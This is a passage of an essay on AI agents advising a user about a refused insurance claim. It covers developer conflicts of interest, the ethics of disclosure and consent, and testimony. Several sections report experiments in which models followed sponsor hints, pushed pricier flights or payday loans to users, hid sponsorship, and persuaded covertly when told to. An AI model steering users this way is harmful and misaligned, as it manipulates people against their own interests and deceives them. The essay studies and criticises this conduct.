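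Advertisers pay the agent's developer to show their products to users who are deciding what to buy. Commercial partners, such as airlines or lenders, pay the developer a share when a user buys from them. These commissions give the developer a reason to advise users badly by rushing them into a purchase. An engagement target gives it a reason to do the opposite and keep them talking to the agent longer than they need to, and a developer can have both incentives at once.

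Mara may also reach the agent through another business that rents the model, such as a bank. That business writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. Developers commonly train models to rank these instructions above the user's. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) say that a hint about sponsors is so effective in the system prompt because of this ranking.

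Some commercial agents have no conflict of this kind. The insurer's own chatbot works for the insurer, and if it is clearly labelled, Mara has no reason to expect disinterested advice from it. A conflict arises when an agent with a seller's interests takes the place of an adviser. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a buyer's assistant should not be a merchant's "commission engine". Merchants who want to sell through AI need a separate agent that is openly commercial and has access to verified facts about their goods. OpenAI has been testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers since September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Such agents could keep the two roles separate, provided users can always tell which agent they are talking to.

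### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange applies fiduciary law's rules on conflicts of interest to developers. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it no longer shapes her judgment. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity. A developer offered a commission by a lender could eliminate the conflict by turning the commission down. It could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping the staff and systems that advise users separate from its dealings with the lender. If it can do neither, its agent should not advise people on how to pay their bills.

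Lange proposes four measures, all of them ways to neutralise conflicts of interest. Engagement staff would be kept separate from designers, independent reviewers would check training and evaluation against users' interests, audit trails would record the grounds for decisions, and identifiable people would answer for those decisions.

Lange doubts that these measures are enough for the engagement interest because of how assistants are trained. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm can put her on a flat salary without changing what she knows about funds. In a commercial assistant, Lange argues, the engagement measure is also what training optimises. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to raise a score. If that score reflects how long people stay or whether they return, the developer's interest in retention has helped to form the dispositions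 that produce the advice, and reorganising the staff afterwards doesn't change those dispositions. Current methods struggle to separate the interest from the dispositions. Lange therefore makes his four measures conditional on engineers learning to do so, and where they can't, he holds that the conflicted activity must stop.

"The activity" could mean training on retention data, which a company could give up while keeping its assistant, though the phrase seems to mean offering the assistant at all. The argument also fits some conflicts better than others. A lender's commission, for example, may influence the assistant through a line in its system prompt rather than through training, and the company could delete that line in a minute.

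### What models do when they have a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

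Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. All four now have successors, which may behave differently. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users whose jobs suggested they were well off and to 49% of those whose jobs suggested they were not.

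To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, then fitted a formula to the choices. It gives the log-odds that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission earned

Here α is the model's baseline lean towards the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to what the user loses, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company gains. Almost all the models had a moderate to high baseline, and most responded to the user's loss. Their response to the size of the commission was much less consistent, though a high baseline leaves little room for such a response to show. The models seem to have followed the hint about sponsors, but less strongly when the user would lose more, and without favouring larger commissions. Capping commissions would therefore probably not change a model's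 behaviour much once the hint was in place. Even when users couldn't afford either flight, the models recommended the more expensive one in 31.5% of trials.

In another experiment, the user asked the model to book a flight with an airline they had already chosen. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when models raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the user's choice, but it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

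Wu and colleagues tested the simplest remedy for a sponsor's influence, which is to instruct the model to act only in the customer's interest. This reduced the sponsor's influence on many models but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often doing so more than 90% of the time. So even a conflict of interest that comes only from a line of text can be hard to counteract by adding another instruction, and it is safer to delete the line.

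Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The results were worse when a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that would also have included warnings against such loans, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings inflated the counts by less than 2%.

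The exact rates in this research are unreliable. Both teams used a second model to classify many of the replies, and in Maier and colleagues' first attempt that model ran out of space before giving its classification, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. GPT-4o also favoured the sponsor less often than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. The broad finding held when the study was repeated, but a difference of ten percentage points is not a sound basis for choosing between two assistants.

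One surprisingly good defence for users was to ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When Maier and colleagues added this request, about thirty tokens long, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Presumably it is hard to recommend a flight at twice the price just after listing the prices. But users have to think of asking for the table, and the options have to differ in ways a table can show. For the payday loans, Maier and colleagues see no such remedy for users and look to safety training.

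### Does it help to tell people?

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for a conflict because the intermediary can keep the money. Erickson would let a fiduciary agent choose between disclosing a conflict, eliminating it and refusing the service. Lange places disclosure under a separate duty of candour and argues that it does not resolve a conflict built into how the company works. Which position is better depends largely on what people do with the information.

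Research on human advisers gives reasons to doubt that disclosing a conflict of interest protects the person being advised. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate, so disclosure left those people worse off. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could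 decide in private.

Both effects might be weaker with software, because an agent has no conscience to relieve, as far as anyone knows, and few people worry about insulting a chatbot. Yet labels did little good in the largest experiment on the question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied how hard the chatbot pushed.

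| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

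The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the accuracy column, people who noticed no bias count as zero, and most people noticed none. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any steering, although those who did could usually name the right books.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. The models praised the sponsored books, but how they treated the other books predicted success better. They added warnings and caveats to those books or described them in a flat line or two. A label on the sponsored book doesn't correct an unfairly dull description of its rival. The labels didn't restrain the models either, and some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

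The experiment is limited because participants weren't spending their own money, a badly chosen novel does little harm, and each person shopped only once. Participants also seemed fairly content with their books. When offered a dollar instead, they kept the book about as often in every condition, and learning about the sponsorship afterwards reduced the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. People might take a label more seriously on a loan or an insurance policy. Still, disclosure seems to work best when it prompts a specific action, such as asking for a comparison table or a second opinion. Mara has little to act on if a disclosure leaves her with the same advice and a vague suspicion.

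The models differed a great deal when Wu and colleagues only hinted at a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues told five models to persuade and found no significant differences between them. The five included newer or related versions of several models that Wu and colleagues had tested. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a well-behaved model protects users better against careless instructions than against deliberate instructions to persuade.

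### Which assistants carry advertising

ChatGPT now shows ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. By the end of August 2026 they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's stated rules, ads must be clearly labeled, stay separate from the model's output and have no influence on its answers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* also describes controls meant to keep ads out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations.

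Google places ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) lists ten countries added in October, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow. In March, Google showed no ads to people who had connected their personal apps to AI Mode, but it has since begun testing them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. On its help page, Google promises not to base ads directly on a Gmail inbox, but says it may use summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from connected apps. It excludes sensitive categories such as health. If Mara's insurer emails her to refuse a claim for a knee scan, her protection may depend on whether Google classes the refused claim as health or as insurance.

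Microsoft runs ads in parts of Copilot. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no official documentation, as of May, of paid advertising inside the Gemini app, Grok, Mistral's Le Chat or DeepSeek. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. The paper describes the companies that do run ads as generally cautious, with clearly labelled sponsored units, and identifies no public system that auctions places within the text of an answer.

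If companies keep to these rules, their ads resemble the neutral placements in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which had no significant effect compared with search. Ads inside the answer are more dangerous, and companies are moving closer to them. Google is planning sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it wants to find "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Even ads kept entirely separate from answers leave Lange's conflict in place, because the developer can show more ads, and so profit, by prolonging the conversation.

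### When the deploying business works against the user

Developers publish rules for how their models should treat instructions from the businesses that deploy them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares a deploying business to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow the business's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct Claude to work against them. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, manipulate them against those interests, or help break consumer protection law at their expense.

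OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the deploying business's instructions, then the user's. Honesty towards users is a default that a business can partly adjust, for example by giving the model a persona. The Model Spec also bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, which addresses OpenAI's conflict of interest more directly than the deploying business's.

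The two companies reach similar results in easy cases. Both allow a shop to have its agent talk only about the shop's goods, and neither wants the agent to defraud a customer. Anthropic starts with protections that a business can't remove, while OpenAI starts with a ranking and limits it by higher rules. Anthropic's approach gives the user a clearer claim when a business's instruction harms her. But neither approach plainly settles the case from Riedl and Desai in which an agent, because of a private deal, pays $450 for something available at $425. The agent doesn't lie and stays within the budget. Whether it has worked against the user depends on whether it was supposed to be her buyer or the shop's assistant, which a model may be unable to determine from a system prompt alone.

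Published rules also describe what a company intends, and conduct can fall short of those intentions. Wu and colleagues' results on undisclosed sponsorship come from models whose developers all claim some commitment to honesty.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Such rules leave control with the company that profits. Kapoor and colleagues would rather change who controls the agent. They argue that large platforms already track people, favour their own products and partners in what they show, and make it hard to leave, and that agents would strengthen each of these powers. Targeted advertising today works on statistical patterns and barely affects most individuals, but an agent that handles someone's whole digital life would know her as well as a close friend does. She would also check less for herself. After some years, leaving would mean starting again with an agent that knows nothing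 about her.

They expect this to happen by default. Platform companies already have the users and the data, and they need to recover billions in investment. Newer AI companies want to become platforms themselves.

Agent advocates would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, preferably on open models, so that a company could not redirect them by changing its strategy. A buyer and a seller could then each have a representative instead of depending on an intermediary with its own interests. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund public models and computing power, and competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking advocates. They also propose credentials that could certify an agent's duty to its user, and clearinghouses to guard against fraud and collusion between agents.

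In fiduciary terms, this is a plan to eliminate the conflict. The experiments on sponsored flights help show how it would work. Judging by Maier and colleagues' figure of 46.9%, open models are no more resistant to sponsors than closed ones, so an advocate running on an open model would be safer mainly because no sponsor could write its system prompt.

Capable agents are expensive to run, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that running them on personal devices will probably be infeasible for some time. They propose public computing power, which won't help Mara any time soon. Advertising pays for free access to ChatGPT. If only subscribers can avoid the conflict of interest, the people for whom $1,400 matters most will tend to have the agents with the most competing interests.

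People may also prefer platform agents because they are likely to be convenient and to benefit from a large company's engineers and security staff. Hundreds of millions of people use platforms' chatbots even though alternatives exist. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some risk from platform agents is a reason to move towards advocates as far as safety allows. This gives policymakers a good reason to support advocates, but it doesn't explain why users would choose them.

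It is also doubtful whether anyone can build a loyal agent. Nobody has solved the technical problem, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and a company that builds such agents will face the same temptations as the platforms. The reply to this doubt is stronger, because an agent can collect posts or messages from several closed services and present them together, so a new service doesn't need to persuade everyone's friends to move first. A small company could build such an agent without the platforms' cooperation if it had a capable enough model and the platforms had no effective way to block it.

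Kapoor and colleagues admit that agents under users' control won't prevent fraud or cybercrime and may even embolden criminals. They answer that these agents target the harms of platform agents, and that with proper safeguards they would be a "pareto improvement", meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claims too much, because platforms would lose revenue, as Kapoor and colleagues intend, and people who rely on services that the revenue supports might lose out too. The better defence is that the gains to users are worth these losses, if the safeguards work.

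### A fee from a rival insurer

Suppose a rival insurer pays Mara's developer a fee for each customer who switches. Her agent could earn the fee without lying. It could describe the appeal in one flat sentence, add that appeals take time and may fail, and then describe the rival's plan warmly for three paragraphs. Switching might be sensible for next year, but it probably wouldn't get this scan paid for, because a new insurer has little reason to take on a claim that the old one refused.

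The developer could eliminate the conflict by declining the fee. It might prefer to accept the same fee from every insurer and call itself impartial. It would then have no reason to favour one insurer over another, but Mara hasn't asked which insurer to choose. The developer would still earn nothing if she appealed and stayed with her current insurer, so it would still have a conflict of interest on the question she did ask.

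Neutralising the fee may be easier in software than in a human adviser. A tester could give the agent thousands of refusal letters, with and without the fee, and vary which insurer pays it. If the advice stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the fee wasn't shaping it. Nobody can run this test on a human adviser, who would remember the client's case from the first time. The test is less useful for the engagement conflict that worries Lange, because the comparison would require a second model trained without the retention measure. It would also miss the fee's effects on the company's plans. For example, a developer might build an excellent tool for switching insurers and never improve how the agent handles appeals.

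In any case, Mara should hear about the fee before the agent compares her options, not in the terms of service. The disclosure should state who pays the fee and that the developer earns nothing from an appeal. The agent should then describe the appeal, including the doctor's note and the 180 days, as fully as it describes the rival's plan.

If its agent fails the test, the developer has to either give up the fee or stop advising people on refused claims. Removing the rival's plan from the conversation would not be enough, because the agent could still talk Mara out of appealing and leave her to find the rival's advertisement later.

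## Knowing and consenting through an agent

Even if the agent had no sponsor and nothing to gain, Mara would be in the odd position of arguing with her insurer about a letter she hasn't read. The agent saves her perhaps an hour and may find something she would have missed, such as a helpful clause elsewhere in her policy. How much she loses by not reading the letter depends on what she needs from it.

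### True belief, knowledge and understanding

Suppose Mara's agent tells her that the insurer refused her claim because it has no record of six weeks of physiotherapy, and she correctly believes this. Her belief would still be true if the agent had failed to open the letter and had guessed the reason from what insurers usually write about knee scans. But she wouldn't know the reason, since the agent might well have told her the same thing if the insurer had refused for a different one. The guess would be good enough for writing this appeal, but only by luck, and she couldn't count on the agent guessing correctly about the next letter.

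On the standard analysis, which Hardwig (1985) sets out in *Epistemic Dependence*, knowing something means believing it, having good reasons to believe it, and being right. Understanding takes more. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes understanding why something is so as being able to follow an explanation, give it in one's own words, and work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. If Mara understands the refusal, she can work out whether a five-week record would satisfy the insurer. If she only knows the reason on her agent's word, she may not be able to. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, identifies this possible gap between knowledge and understanding as a drawback of relying on others uncritically.

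Reading the original doesn't guarantee understanding either. An insurer's letter may state a rule without explaining it, and an agent that looked up the medical guideline behind the rule could help Mara understand more than she would from the letter alone.

### The case for relying on others

Hardwig starts from how much people believe without having the evidence, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer or that a car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. His argument that such beliefs can be rational goes roughly as follows:

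1. A layperson often hasn't done the relevant inquiry, isn't competent to do it, can't assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it.
2. She can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has done the inquiry and has good reasons for his view.
3. If such second-hand reasons didn't justify her belief, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more. Hardwig finds this paradoxical.
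4. So her belief is justified. Since the expert's judgment on the matter is better than hers, she should usually defer to it, even when her own objection still seems good to her.

Hardwig extends the argument to knowledge with a 1983 particle physics paper that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or only the group knows them, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

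This is a strong argument for relying on others in general, but it covers only part of what Mara's agent does. She can read the letter herself, since it is short and in her own language, and none of the conditions in the first premise applies to it. Hardwig criticizes the person who tries to think for herself about everything, but he allows that people can choose where to be independent. Mara might sensibly leave her parking permit to the agent and read a $1,400 refusal herself. She has a much stronger reason to defer to the agent on whether insurers usually accept a doctor's note, because she knows nothing about that and can't quickly find out.

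Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. A developer's conflict of interest therefore weakens Mara's reasons for believing the agent's advice, even when the advice is correct.

### Goldman's five tests

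Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig makes the layperson's trust blind. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking one expert more credible than another. Goldman asked how she could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald has since posed the same problem for two AI systems. Mara would face this problem if her agent told her that a doctor's note would be enough and another company's agent told her that she also needed the clinic's attendance records.

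Mara could begin with the agents' arguments. Goldman thinks novices can rarely judge an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return. He gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies, though he warns that a well-coached witness can give them too. With language models, speed and polish are not evidence of being right, since a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. It can also produce a plausible rebuttal to almost anything. But Mara can ask each agent to quote the words it relies on and then look them up in the letter. There she can see that the first agent has overstated its case, because the insurer wrote only that a note *may* be enough.

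Agreement among experts is Goldman's second kind of evidence, and he uses probability theory to show when it counts. Let H be the claim that a note will be enough, X the event that one agent asserts H, and Y the event that another does. The force of the first agent's assertion is the ratio

P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H),

which compares how likely the agent is to assert H if it is true with how likely it is to do so if it is false. When both agents assert H, the ratio becomes

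[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] ÷ [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and not-H)].

The second agent adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when H is true than when H is false. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent asserts H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If Mara starts out undecided, one assertion makes her 80% confident, and a second, independent assertion raises her confidence to about 94%. If the second agent merely repeats the first, she stays at 80%, however many such agents she consults. Goldman's example of this kind of repetition is a guru with slavish followers.

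Mara may not know whether a second agent is just repeating the first one's reading. Two differently branded agents can run on the same model, and Simon and colleagues warn that companies in many sectors depend on a few models with the same vulnerabilities. Asking one agent the same question twice may expose a random slip, but it won't expose a misreading that the model makes every time. Goldman allows that a second expert can add support after hearing the first one's reasons, provided he examines them critically. So Mara would do better to give a different model both the letter and the first reading, and ask it to look for mistakes.

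Credentials are harder to apply to AI agents. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, in which the people who award it vouch for the holder's methods and basic knowledge. The nearest equivalents for AI are scores on exams and benchmarks. But an exam tests only a sample of what someone can do, and examiners infer the rest from experience of how people learn. Freiman and Miller (2020) point out in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that computers make different mistakes from people, and that a small error in the input can cause a large one in the output. An agent that passed a law exam might still misread a badly scanned table of dates.

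Mara can use Goldman's test of interests and biases if she can find out who pays the developer. Goldman thinks this is often among the easier things for a novice to discover. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The test fails when both sources have similar interests. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what novices should do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are, and suspects this is the usual situation.

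The remaining evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. A novice seems unable to judge an expert's past answers in a field she doesn't know, but Goldman replies that a claim can be beyond ordinary people at one time and obvious to them later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. Similarly, once the insurer replies, a user can check the agent's prediction that a note would be enough. But one user sees very few such replies, and the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. A consumer organisation could do much better by running each new version on old refusal letters whose outcomes it already knew, and publishing the results.

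*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the whole project because such efforts won't reliably leave a novice with a better justified judgment. That may be right for science and medicine, but Mara's case is easier because the insurer decides what it will accept. She can telephone and ask, or send both documents.

### A witness or a thermometer

Goldman's tests are for assessing a speaker, and Mara's agent may not be one. If it is an instrument, she should treat its report like a thermometer reading, but if it is something like a witness, she might be entitled to take its word.

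The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that only persons testify, because persons have intentions, desires and motives. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, calls this the orthodox view, on which a chatbot is at most an instrument. Yet Lackey's definition of testimony, as quoted by Freiman (2024) in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, seems to leave room for machines. It says that a speaker testifies to something by an act of communication if she reasonably intends to convey it, or if others can reasonably take the act as conveying it, as Mara can with her agent's messages.

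Lackey claims that people can testify to what they don't believe, as when a creationist teacher teaches evolution accurately. Freiman and Miller find this hard to reconcile with the view that machines can't testify. If testifying doesn't require belief, they ask, following Billy Wheeler, why couldn't a machine do it? They propose the notion of quasi-testimony. A machine's words qualify if its designers built it to produce them in a way that feels to the hearer sufficiently like testimony, and if the words meet a standard of accuracy like the one for a person speaking in that setting. A computer's gate announcement at an airport would count. A machine's words can even be insincere because of its designers' intentions, as when a call centre's system tells all callers they are third in the queue to keep them on the line.

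Sanford Goldberg objects that a machine's output is not testimony, because nobody vouches for that particular output. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general, but only Sam is responsible for believing that she has a fever of 38.2°C. If Penny tells him that the clinic is open, however, she vouches for that specific claim. Freiman and Miller reply that a message can still be testimony when each person who relays it vouches only for having passed it on correctly. In their example, a policeman asks after his wife through a chain of neighbours, who pass back the message that she is fine.

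The reply works for part of what Mara's agent does. The policeman's chain ends with his wife, who knows how she feels. When the agent quotes the insurer's letter, the chain ends with the insurer, which can be held to what it wrote. But no person at the end of the chain has claimed that a note will settle the matter, as the agent adds.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that machines can't testify. They follow Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending it and acting on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, without knowing that this is a reason to leave, hasn't really made the claim. They argue that machines can't be responsible for what they do, so machines can't "stand behind their words", and their output justifies a belief only where people accept responsibility for it. Almotahari (2025),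 in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, similarly argues that language models aren't partners in cooperative conversation, because such partners owe each other respect and we don't owe respect to language models.

Others try to avoid the choice. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that makes a claim, is produced without direct human involvement, and strikes hearers as like a person's. Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel pulled both ways. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) find serious arguments both for and against chatbot assertion. Bell doubts that new categories help anyone decide when to rely on AI, and would treat it as if it were a human testifier wherever the comparison is useful.

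The answer affects what Mara may assume and whom she may resent. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may accept what someone tells her unless she has stronger reasons not to. Goldberg argues that reliance on an instrument is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, so if her agent is an instrument, Mara would need grounds such as its track record or a trustworthy manufacturer. In Annette Baier's account, which Freiman discusses, betrayal is possible only where there is trust, and mere reliance can lead only to disappointment. Mara can feel let down by a careless human adviser and demand an explanation, but if her agent makes the same mistake, she has to take the complaint to the people who built it.

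Sparrow and Flenady go a little too far if they mean that nobody could learn anything from a machine whose makers disclaim responsibility. A long record of accurate reports would be a reason to believe the next one. They could reply that Mara would then be using the output as evidence, as a botanist uses tree rings, and not taking anyone's word. For now, that seems the right way for her to use an agent. Chatbots talk like advisers, which encourages her to take their word, but the companies behind them withdraw the assurance that would justify this when they warn that chatbots make mistakes.

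### Experiments on summaries

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested whether people learn less from AI summaries than from ordinary web links. Across seven experiments, 10,462 participants used one or the other to learn about a subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the summaries reported shallower knowledge and were less invested in the advice they wrote. Their advice was sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. The difference appeared even when the core facts were the same, and adding web links to the summaries didn't remove it. Reported depth and the quality of advice measure understanding only indirectly, but the two agree.

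Few people open the sources cited in an AI summary, so the links protect few readers. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. This wasn't an experiment, and the searches that produce summaries may need less checking.

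Another result favours the agent. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz and colleagues had a model rewrite 31 difficult texts in plainer language while keeping nearly all the content. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either the originals or the rewritten versions and then answer multiple-choice questions. Readers of the plainer versions got 3.9 percentage points more right overall, with a gain of 14.6 points on biomedical papers but only 3.5 on legal texts. Rewriting a letter in full seems to be different from summarising it, and Mara can ask for either.

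How people use an AI assistant also seems to affect how much they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who handed the work over to it. The sample is small and programming is very different from insurance, but people want agents so that they can hand work over.

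### Does Mara know why the insurer refused?

Suppose Mara has read only one sentence from her agent: "They turned you down because your physiotherapy paperwork is missing." The sentence is accurate. If she has decent grounds for relying on the agent, she knows why the insurer refused, in the vicarious way that Hardwig describes. (How often agents get such sentences wrong is another matter.)

But she doesn't know much. Suppose she calls the insurer, and a clerk asks whether her records cover six weeks or six sessions. Six sessions could fit into three weeks. The letter would have shown her why the clerk asks, but the agent's sentence doesn't. She also can't tell from that sentence whether the insurer doubts that she had the treatment or merely lacks proof, which might affect how annoyed she is when she calls.

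So she knows why the insurer refused but doesn't yet understand the reason. The agent could show her the two sentences that state it, in the insurer's words, above its own explanation. It could also ask her what she thinks she needs to send, much as clinicians ask patients to repeat an instruction in their own words. Doing this for every letter would be too tiresome, but it is worth a minute when $1,400 is at stake.

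### When the agent clicks "agree"

To file the appeal online, the agent has to accept the terms of the insurer's website. Mara will never see them. There is a simple argument that she doesn't consent to them:

1. A person consents to terms only if she understands, at least in substance, what they commit her to.
2. The agent reads the terms and Mara doesn't, so she doesn't understand them.
3. The agent's reading gives her no understanding unless it tells her what it read.
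4. So when the agent clicks "agree", Mara has not consented.

The first premise comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define informed consent as authorisation that a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. Contract law requires much less. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly all American states have adopted, lets software form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. Mara may therefore be bound by terms she never consented to in the moral sense.

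One objection is that people didn't read terms before they had agents either, so the argument would count against their consent then too. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed the clause. But this shows only that clicking "agree" without reading wasn't consent either. An agent could improve matters, because it does read the terms and could warn the user about such a clause.

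A better objection is to the first premise. People often consent to things through someone they have authorised, without knowing the details, but they have to understand the authority they are giving. Whether this makes Mara's consent valid depends on which kind of authority the agent has.

When a patient can't decide on treatment, a surrogate, usually a close relative, is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. Doctors accept that error rate because an unconscious patient can't answer. An AI agent whose user can answer has no such excuse for guessing what the user would agree to, however well it knows them.

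A power of attorney is a closer match, because a competent adult grants it, sets its limits and can revoke it. A general grant doesn't cover everything. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, another American model statute, someone with general authority over a person's affairs still needs an express grant to give away her property or change the beneficiary of her life insurance. The drafters evidently thought that a person who signs a broad authority doesn't have such acts in mind, and that a mistake or an abuse would do serious harm.

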